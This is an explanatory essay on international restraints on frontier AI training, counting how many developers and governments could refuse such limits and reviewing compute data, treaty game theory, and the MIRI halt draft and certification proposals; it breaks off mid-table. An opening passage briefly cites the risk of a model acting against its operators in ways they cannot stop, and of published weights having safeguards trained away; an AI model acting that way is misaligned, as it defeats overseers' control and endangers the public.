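# Counting AI Holdouts by Jurisdiction Rather than by Organization

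## How many organizations and how many governments could refuse

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies train them on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some researchers and politicians want to limit how far that training may go. A restraint is a binding limit on training AI models above some level of capability or compute, or on publishing their weights. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Weights are the numerical parameters of a finished model, and whoever has them can run it. A company's promise to slow down is not a restraint, because the company may drop it.

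A holdout is a company or government that could break a restraint and refuses to accept it. A country with no frontier developer and no large stock of chips lacks that ability, so its refusal to sign has little effect, at least until a developer moves there.

Suppose that nine of ten capable developers stop at the limit and the tenth carries on. The world then contains a model above the limit, which the other nine gave up profits to prevent. If the danger is that such a model helps someone build a biological weapon, or acts against its operators in ways they cannot stop, the harm will not stay inside the country where the model was trained. Publishing the weights spreads the danger faster. Once a developer posts them, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Other governments may have months to press a holdout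 to abandon a training run, but uploading the weights takes only an afternoon.

This is a weakest-link problem, in which the least cooperative actor decides the outcome for everyone. How well that description fits depends on the purpose of the restraint. If the aim is that no model above the limit should exist anywhere, one breach defeats it. A holdout that starts well behind the leaders does less damage if the aim is to gain a few years, because it needs time to reach the limit. In both cases the number of actors that could refuse matters, but how much it matters depends on whether they decide independently.

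### Home, host and supplier states

Jurisdiction means a state's legal power over people, firms, goods and places. In a count of jurisdictions, it means the state itself. A single training run can fall under several jurisdictions.

Suppose ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, trains a model in a Malaysian data center on Nvidia servers rented from a cloud company in Singapore. China is the home state, where the developer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and Beijing can order ByteDance's managers to stop. Malaysia is the host state, where the data center stands, and it can send inspectors or cut the power. The United States and Taiwan are supplier states, whose firms provide a hard-to-replace input to AI chips. Nvidia designs the processors in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to the *AI Index Report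 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Taiwan counts as a jurisdiction because its authorities have power over this supply in practice, whatever other governments think of its status. Other states supply machinery and memory. Singapore also has some influence over the deal through the cloud company.

The invented example closely resembles a reported case. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a digest of Financial Times reporting, describes a lease ByteDance planned through a Singapore cloud firm. Lenders have withheld about $500 million in credit for it amid new US rules on Chinese access to chips through cloud providers. Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply.

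Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where production happens. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but activity in Switzerland to only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one position and Vietnam hosts four. They add that neither connection alone establishes government control, which matters when converting a list of companies into a list of governments. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, sees no settled balance between the leading companies and the state in the United States, and cites the Pentagon's decision to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. If that is right, treating a country's companies as a single unit under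 its government is more justified for China than for the United States.

### The developers who could refuse

A developer counts as frontier-capable if it has trained a general-purpose model no more than about a year behind the best public one. The one-year cutoff is a judgment call, made because a restraint has to bind the developers who could soon reach the limit as well as the leader. At least eight organizations qualify, and they come from two countries.

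The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five of these organizations had in use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the totals in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing power. The explorer covers no Chinese developers.

| Developer | Home state | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100 equivalents) |
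|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | United States | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 615,000 |
| Alibaba | China | no estimate |
| ByteDance | China | no estimate |
| DeepSeek | China | no estimate |

The ranking is loose at the top, since the range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

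Estimates differ on how far the Chinese developers lag. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that a DeepSeek model briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. These findings are compatible, because a small gap in scores can take months to close. By either measure, the leading Chinese developers probably pass a one-year test. Other Chinese startups, such as Moonshot AI, plausibly pass too, which would add organizations to the count but no governments.

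The nearest candidate from a third state is Mistral, in Paris. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, describe Mistral's and DeepSeek's results as "below but comparable to frontier models". That description is too vague to show that Mistral is less than a year behind, so Mistral is not on the list. They also argue that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI alone, but that a group of them could by pooling chips, data and researchers.

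The number of governments depends on the cutoff. With a limit of six months instead of a year, the Brookings estimate might exclude every Chinese developer and leave the United States as the only home state. A much looser test, such as having produced any model that specialists consider notable, brings in six. A restraint set far below the current frontier would therefore need more governments than one set near it.

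### What each home state holds

The newest figures give the United States a larger lead in compute than in models.

| | AI compute received since 2022 | Notable models, 2025 | Frontier-capable developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 | 5 |
| China | about 10% | 30 | at least 3 |
| All other states | about 18% | 8 | none |

The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated October 27, 2026, and the Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. The 18 percent is the remainder, which includes the EU. The model counts come from the AI Index. The Next Web (2026) reports 50 for the United States and 30 for China, up from 15 the year before. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports 31 for China and gives the remaining counts, which are five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

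An earlier estimate still in circulation, published by Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, gave the United States about 75 percent of world AI compute, China 15 and the EU 5. The first two numbers come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025. The 15 and 10 percent figures for China measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that its share fell by a third. The cluster count relied on sites that Epoch could identify, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. In a chart in the memo by Abecassis and colleagues, the American, Chinese and other G7 totals for October 2025 add up to only about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, whereas the AI Index puts the world total at 17.1 million.

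The October 2026 figures rest on customs records instead. The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the chips cross a border on the way to their users. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report citing Epoch's work, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but about 10 percent by processing power, because China relies more on weaker chips.

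Customs data also have gaps, most obviously from smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Any dataset that assigns these chips to the country where they first landed will understate China's share. Official secrecy also lowers the count, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not the foreign servers that Chinese companies rent.

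A country's share of AI compute is also a poor guide to whether anyone there could train a frontier model. The five American developers in the first table together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of the AI Index's world total. The rest went to other companies and other purposes, and Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. So a state may have many chips but no developer able to train a frontier model with them. The clearest example is the 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China. That is more than China has, but many states share it, and none of them has a developer that passes the test.

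China's 10 percent of the world's compute looks like enough for a holdout, even though no single company controls all of it. If 660,000 H100 equivalents are a third of its compute, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, somewhat more than Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI. Epoch estimates that a developer with 1 million could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, though today's models need far more compute than GPT-4 did.

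### When headquarters, parent, staff and data centers lie apart

If each developer is assigned to the state of its ultimate parent, there are two home states. This rule matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but whose parent is based in California. Counting by the laboratory's own headquarters would add the United Kingdom as a third home state, and British law does apply to the offices and staff in London. But Google owns the chips and can move the work, so the American government has more power over the laboratory.

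Statisticians face the same choice and don't all make it the same way. Data Party THU lists twelve notable models for Google and one for the United Kingdom, so the AI Index can have credited Britain with at most one of Google's models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides each model in Epoch's database of notable models equally among the countries associated with it. Even under this more generous rule, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute, though the calculation leaves out models without a published or estimated compute figure.

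Counting by legal registration would give stranger results. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, but the Cayman Islands could not stop Alibaba from training a model in Hangzhou. Headquarters are a better guide because that is where a government can find a company's managers, engineers and bank accounts.

Staff are the most scattered of the four. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many governments therefore have a claim on some of the people who build frontier models, but few could use it to halt a training run, since a citizen who works in San Francisco answers mainly to American law.

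Data centers change the count most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These providers are also American, so the US government has separate authority over the developer and the owner of the chips, even when the data center is abroad. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate. Chinese developers who rent in Southeast Asia, by contrast, must deal with a home state, a host state and a supplier state, which may all want different things. Adding Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as hosts and Taiwan as a supplier raises the count from two governments to seven, not including the other suppliers or any further hosts.

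Not every data center abroad belongs in that sum. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A limit on training would not restrict running finished models for customers. A host state matters to such a limit only if the clusters on its soil are large enough to train a frontier model and a developer can use them. Public data seldom show whether a developer can, because many of these clusters are available remotely and their location does not reveal who is using them.

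## When fewer actors means less risk of refusal

Suppose a restraint needs the consent of n actors, and each independently refuses with probability p. The probability that all of them accept is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, twenty firms all accept 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), and four governments all accept 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Nobody has measured p for firms or governments, so 0.1 and the other inputs below are only illustrations. With eight developers and two home states, roughly the count in 2026, the same p gives 43 and 81 percent.

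Refusal need not be selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good and could each take some step alone. If each agent follows its own judgment, someone takes the step more often than is optimal. Publishing a model's weights is such a step. If twenty well-meaning firms each have an independent 10 percent chance of judging publication harmless, the chance that at least one publishes is 88 percent.

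### How reluctant a government may be

Moving the decision from firms to governments helps only if governments are not much more likely to refuse. Let a state have m firms and let its government refuse with probability q. Left to themselves, the firms all accept with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If the government decides for them, the chance is 1 − q. The government is therefore the better bet when

q < 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

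With five firms and p at 0.1, the break-even is 41 percent, which is the chance that at least one of the five refuses. A government can therefore be four times as likely to refuse as any one of its firms and still improve the odds. If four governments each refused 41 percent of the time, the overall chance that none refuses would fall back to 12 percent. The break-even is 27 percent for a state with three firms and 10 percent for a state with one, so the gain comes from states with several firms.

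The formula counts a government's refusal as a breach even if its firms stop voluntarily, because those firms could resume at any time.

### Firms that escape and states that take them in

A government's consent binds its firms only while they stay within its reach. Suppose each of the twenty firms has a 2 percent chance of escaping a consenting government's reach, either by moving or by training on rented chips abroad. The chance that none escapes is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, which lowers the chance that the restraint holds from 66 percent to 44 percent. The drop is large because the risk applies to each of twenty firms. At about 8 percent per firm, the restraint is no more likely to hold than if the firms had been asked directly.

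If we add a fifth state outside the agreement, the restraint holds 22 percent of the time. This state has an even chance of welcoming firms that want to leave, and if it does, at least one moves there.

That result assumes that the fifth state gives firms a new way out, in addition to the escapes already counted. If it were the only way out, and the 2 percent risk applied only when it welcomed the firms, the chance would be 55 percent. A willing host therefore does the most harm when it attracts firms that would otherwise have stayed and complied.

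### Decisions that depend on each other

Real decisions are rarely independent, because firms share investors and competitors, and governments watch each other. In the table, every actor has a 10 percent chance of refusal, and only how the refusals depend on one another changes.

| How decisions relate | All twenty firms accept | All four governments accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 66% |
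| Half the time nobody refuses; half the time each refuses with probability 0.2 | 51% | 70% |
| Everyone accepts or refuses together | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals overlap as little as possible | 0% | 60% |

The second row might describe a world that alternates between good relations and tense ones. This lowers the risk of at least one refusal far more for twenty firms than for four governments, so the advantage of counting governments shrinks from 53 points to 20 (calculated before rounding). Correlation inside a state also lowers the break-even. If five firms in one country always decide alike, they count as one actor, and their government carries less risk only if it refuses less than 10 percent of the time, instead of less than 41 percent.

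For governments, the dependence can have a strategic cause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work). In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Both states pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if the prize for winning matters more to them.

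Between these cases, each state would pause if it were sure the other would. Both then consent or neither does, so multiplying two separate probabilities understates the chance of agreement. But in another region of the model, the leading state prefers to pause while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. No agreement forms, even though only two governments have to consent. So p depends partly on the capability gap and on what each government expects from the other, and it can change quickly when either does.

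### Needing every state and needing one supplier

The arithmetic reverses for states that supply chip inputs. Suppose that four states each control one input that chipmakers cannot replace, and that each is independently willing to withhold it from a holdout with probability 0.3. A single willing state can stop the flow of new chips to the holdout, and the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If all four had to consent, the chance would be 0.3⁴, or under 1 percent.

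If all four make the same input and buyers can switch between them, all four must agree to withhold it before it becomes unavailable. Many real cases probably lie between these extremes. If each of the four inputs has two suppliers in different states, both must withhold it, which happens 9 percent of the time for any one input. The chance that at least one input becomes unavailable is then 31 percent, less than half the original 76 percent.

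Correlation also has the opposite effect here. If the same pressures make all four suppliers willing or unwilling together, the 76 percent falls to 30 percent. A cutoff also stops only new chips, so a holdout can keep training with those it already has.

The economics paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes these two structures as rules for turning individual efforts into a shared benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, which fits a strict limit on training, the smallest contribution determines the benefit, so each member has a veto. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of polio eradication, which succeeds only if every country takes part. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the benefit, much as one state can cut off an irreplaceable input.

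Hirshleifer finds that undersupply is much milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than when contributions simply add up. A government that knows all the others have stopped training cannot leave the job to them, because its own refusal would undo their work. A supplier state, however, can leave the job to another supplier, keep its sales and still benefit from the result. The 0.3 in the example is therefore unlikely to stay fixed. When more states are able to cut off the chip supply, there are more chances that one will act, but each also has a better reason to wait.

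### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or keep to it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore examines which treaties would survive on self-interest alone. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the members do not want to rewrite the terms. In Barrett's models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

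*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) calculates how large a group of cooperating countries can get. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets −c + dz and each defecting country gets bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, and d and b are the benefits that each cooperator brings to fellow cooperators and to defectors, respectively (with c > d ≥ b > 0). Signatories who decide jointly will cooperate only if there are more than c/d of them, and membership settles at the smallest whole number above c/d.

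In one of Barrett's examples there are five countries, b and d are 3, and c is 4. The ratio is 1.33, so two countries sign. Each signatory gets 2, while the three that stay out get 6. A third country would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the two members left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing, so neither leaves. If all five cooperated, each would get 11.

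Barrett also lets the countries meet repeatedly and punish cheating. Full cooperation among N countries then lasts only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

To punish a cheat, the other countries have to stop cooperating for a while, which leaves them with b each. If they forgave the cheat at once, each would get −c + dN. The more countries there are, the more they gain by forgiving, and the less credible the threat to punish becomes. With the numbers above, the limit is 2.33 countries, so two can sustain full cooperation but three cannot. Two can do so for any values that fit the model. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls the gap between two and three players "a huge qualitative difference".

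This favors a restraint that needs only two governments. It also means that adding a third could do more harm than the simple formula implies, where the chance of consent falls only from 81 percent to 73 percent. The limit can be higher, with as many as 150 countries cooperating fully when c is 149 and b and d are 1. But in this model large memberships hold where cooperation brings little, because the values that raise the limit also shrink the total gain.

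A small treaty can also be stable and still fail as a restraint. In Barrett's example there are three free riders, and the two signatories still benefit because every contribution adds something. Under a strict limit on training, the signatories' restraint would achieve nothing if any of the three broke the limit, so the members have to include every state capable of breaking it.

A capable state has less reason to free ride on such a treaty than in Barrett's calculations, because staying out destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy without joining. It again has a reason to stay out if it would gain from being the only one above the limit. Barrett's model treats countries as identical and gives them no gain from being ahead, so on this point the model by Roussel and colleagues is closer to AI.

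### Thresholds, entry clauses and penalties

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that the prospects for cooperation are much better when everyone knows exactly where a disaster begins and the loss would be very large. The paper illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players had €40 each. If they contributed less than €120 in total, each had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever money they had left. The players could not communicate, and five of the ten groups failed to reach the target.

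Barrett calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one player withdrew, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them. The sixth could then pay the missing €36 or face the likely loss, and could expect to keep €4 either way, compared with €20 inside the treaty.

In this model, uncertainty about where the disaster begins normally makes coordination collapse, while uncertainty about how bad it would be changes little. With AI, nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so a government can always argue that slightly more is safe. A legal limit makes the rule clear to everyone, but it does not make crossing the line immediately harmful, as crossing a known natural threshold would be.

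The number of actors also affects how willing each one is to stop first. An actor that stops first takes a certain loss, but benefits only if all the others stop too. It will accept if the benefit, multiplied by the chance that all the others accept, exceeds the loss. With p at 0.1 and four governments, the other three all accept 73 percent of the time, so the benefit has to be at least 1.4 times the loss. With twenty firms, it has to be at least 7.4 times the loss.

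A minimum participation clause removes this risk because the treaty binds nobody until enough states have joined. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports experiments in which such clauses worked very well when the best outcome required every player to join. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked worthwhile coalitions, possibly because they resented the free riders. This favors a clause that requires every capable government to join, though each could then hold up the treaty to extract concessions.

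Such a clause is less useful for keeping members in the treaty. It implies a threat that the rest will abandon the treaty if one leaves, which the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, judged is usually not credible. The threat may be more credible for a strict limit on training, where one defection leaves the others with little to protect. But if the treaty aims only to gain a few years, the remaining members might well keep to it.

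Penalties on outsiders can do more. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, bans trade in the restricted chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett argues that this threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. By the same logic, firms that move abroad to avoid a restraint weaken it but also give its members a reason to stop trading with the states that host them.

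Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model tariffs on non-members. With their payoffs, an ordinary self-enforcing treaty would have three members regardless of the number of countries. Tariffs can create a tipping point, beyond which every remaining country does better by joining. If non-members are allowed to retaliate, the tariffs either fail to change the incentive to free ride or leave two stable outcomes, in which all countries join or none do.

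In the laboratory games, groups in which any single player could impose the link to trade tried it more often, but coordinated less reliably and did worse overall, than groups that needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. A chip embargo against a non-party would probably resemble the games with retaliation, unless the non-party had nothing its suppliers wanted.

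## The view that a few governments would be enough

The case for relying on governments starts with their power to restrain developers without the developers' agreement, a power no company has over its rivals. A government can require a license to train large models, send inspectors, fine a developer that breaks the terms and close one that keeps breaking them. If the US government accepted a limit and enforced it, the five American frontier-capable developers would have to comply. If the Chinese government did the same, the limit would also bind at least three more developers.

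Governments already control private industries to keep promises to other states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists several American precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make US companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. Governments also routinely supervise private sites closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

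Some developers might welcome a government order to stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A law that stopped all developers at once would remove much of the risk of stopping first. Counting the firms that would not stop voluntarily would therefore overstate how many would resist a law.

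The United States would gain little by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, which is close to the seven-month gap Finke assumes. A pause by both countries would last longer, but if nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So even on this view, two governments can only begin the pause, and they have to use the time to bring in other states. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow, because few could easily resist the United States and China acting together. The two could offer security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, and threaten sanctions against those that don't.

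### The draft agreement for a halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization best known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The Council decides by consensus, so each has a veto. A technical body tracks chips, inspects sites and proposes new limits. Its director can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other states can join the agreement without joining the Council. They can suggest amendments, but only the Council can adopt them, and only its members can admit new members. The Council's small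 size makes the rules easy to adapt, but every other government is asked to accept rules that two rivals control.

The limits apply to the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
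| Below 10²² | No restriction |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an older model | Ban |

The top limit is so low that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve.

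A low limit also increases the number of states that could break it. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost roughly $31 million. Many governments and a good number of companies and universities could afford that.

### Finding the chips

Parties would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Those chips would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on a cluster below the limit would be possible but slow. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared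 facility and use them over a network.

Small clusters are harder to find. Satellites can spot a site with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, heat and electrical substations. A thousand H100s draw only about 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, so the authorities would have to rely on sales records, interviews, informants and inspections. Under a timetable in the draft's appendix, states would register the largest clusters on the first day and clusters of 100 chips by day 100, but clusters of 16 chips only in the second year, which does not fit the 120-day deadline. A state or company that wanted to hide a thousand chips would have its best opportunity in the first months.

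Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. Companies could keep running existing models for their customers, while inspectors looked for signs of training by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning work that operators declare. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could help separate the two. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Models have advanced a lot since then. If they can now do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

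### Limits on research

A cap on compute would not stay effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it is possible.

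The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts the design of better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Each government would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff by the authors' estimate, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development.

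A government's consent is least certain to bind its own people when the agreement covers algorithms. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Algorithms are also much easier to move abroad than data centers.

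### Checking the two founders

The United States and China would each run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learns. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member states. If someone reported a hidden site, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

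The Council can order that inspection only by consensus. With two members on the Council, China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own soil, and probably also a finding that it was in violation. The procedure is a real check on smaller members, but the two states that matter most would rely mainly on their own intelligence and ability to respond to check each other.

That response could go as far as force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, and milder pressure has failed or time is short, members could take what the draft calls protective actions, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Members would promise not to treat such actions as aggression if they are measured. That promise may hold when the target is a small state that has ignored repeated warnings, but a nuclear power would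 need great restraint to keep it after another nuclear power struck its data center.

### What happens to those outside

Parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stays out, and would sell it other advanced chips only with the technical body's permission. This is a serious threat because only a few companies make the most important inputs. A non-party could still rent chips in a member state, but inspectors would monitor those chips like all others. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban such rentals if necessary.

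Joining therefore brings a benefit as well as a duty, because only members may own large numbers of AI chips, which they could use under supervision. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) offers a similar bargain, in which a state without nuclear weapons can have reactors if it accepts inspections.

The agreement could not work without Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as an equal party. The NPT offers a way around this too. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

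The NPT also shows how such a system fails. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb despite UN sanctions. The world has lived with those four exceptions for decades, but Scher and colleagues think one exception would be enough for disaster, so their draft is strict about leaving. A member must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time, and accept that the others may still act against it afterwards.

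### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which predates the MIRI draft, relies on trade, whereas the MIRI draft would ultimately rely on force. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave individual firms and models to national regulators.

To earn a certificate, a state would first pass laws that require licenses. In one version, a developer would need a license for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and another to operate as a large-scale training firm. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a license, and would lose it if they rented computing power to an unlicensed developer. The organization would then examine whether the laws meet its standards and whether the state can enforce them. A government without enough experts could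 ask the organization to inspect firms on its behalf, but would impose any penalties itself.

Both designs use the figure of 10²⁴, but a run of that size is illegal under the MIRI draft, while here the developer can apply for permission. Certification becomes a restraint only if the members agree on a standard that requires every regulator to refuse runs above some limit. The design's advantage is that members could start with ordinary safety rules and add such a limit later without building a new institution.

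Suppose a developer moves to a state that has refused certification and trains a model there. Certified states would bar imports of AI products from that state, and of other goods made with the help of uncertified AI. A car company that used the model to design its cars could lose its foreign markets, even though it had no part in the training. It would then have a reason to press its government to seek certification. Certified states would also stop selling AI chips and other inputs to the uncertified state. They would need to share information about license decisions so that a buyer refused by one could not buy from another.

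A trade ban of this kind usually suffers from free riding. To counter this, Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification. Each member would write the bans into its own trade law, so enforcement would continue by default. A government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Barrett and Dannenberg's tariff games worked similarly once membership passed the tipping point. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the system would fall back to voluntary bans or collapse.

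Software is harder to stop at a border than cars are. Customs officers can't see which model a designer used, and when a developer publishes open weights, there may be no seller to punish. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, since Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and more difficult. This is a large exception, because a government that wants a powerful model for its own use doesn't need to export anything made with it.

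### The record of the models for certification

Trager and colleagues borrow from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN agencies that set standards for flying and shipping and audit how well governments supervise them. The Financial Action Task Force does the same for measures against money laundering and terrorist financing. All three assess governments and leave it to other states to act on the findings. They have no power to close an airline, a shipping company or a bank.

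States do act in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can keep their airlines out of the United States if they don't. China recognizes foreign flight crew licenses only when the issuing state meets the same standards. Governments can also act quickly on their own. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai in 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport.

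Some states fail to comply because they lack the means. When an ICAO audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and the country resolved the concern. Many governments would also lack the means to regulate AI, so a certifying body would probably need to train regulators as well as assess them.

The shipping record is more mixed. Trager and colleagues report that writing enforcement into domestic law has worked well for parts of maritime regulation. But shipowners have long been able to register vessels in states such as Panama and Liberia, wherever they live. The rules work for these ships largely because the ships must call at ports in other countries, where the authorities can inspect and detain them.

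Some governments pass the right laws and then do little with them, so the Financial Action Task Force grades results separately from laws, against 11 outcomes. It also puts states with weak controls on a public grey or black list. An AI body would need a similar test, because a government can copy a licensing law more easily than it can build a working inspectorate.

These cases show that governments will change their rules to keep access to foreign markets. They provide less evidence about how many accidents or crimes the three bodies prevented. Broader research gives some support for tying rules to trade. Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded in 2022 that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but Trager and colleagues note that treaties with trade or finance provisions did much better in that study.

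The comparison with AI is weakest where a state can do without foreign customers. An international airline has to land in other countries, and a bank that moves money abroad needs foreign banks, but an AI model can be valuable to a government that keeps it entirely for its own use.

### Two founders or thirty-three

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts by assuming that a limit on training compute is signed by a larger group of 33 states (China and all 32 NATO members).

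| Design | Governments needed at the start | Governments needed for it to work fully |
|---|---|---|
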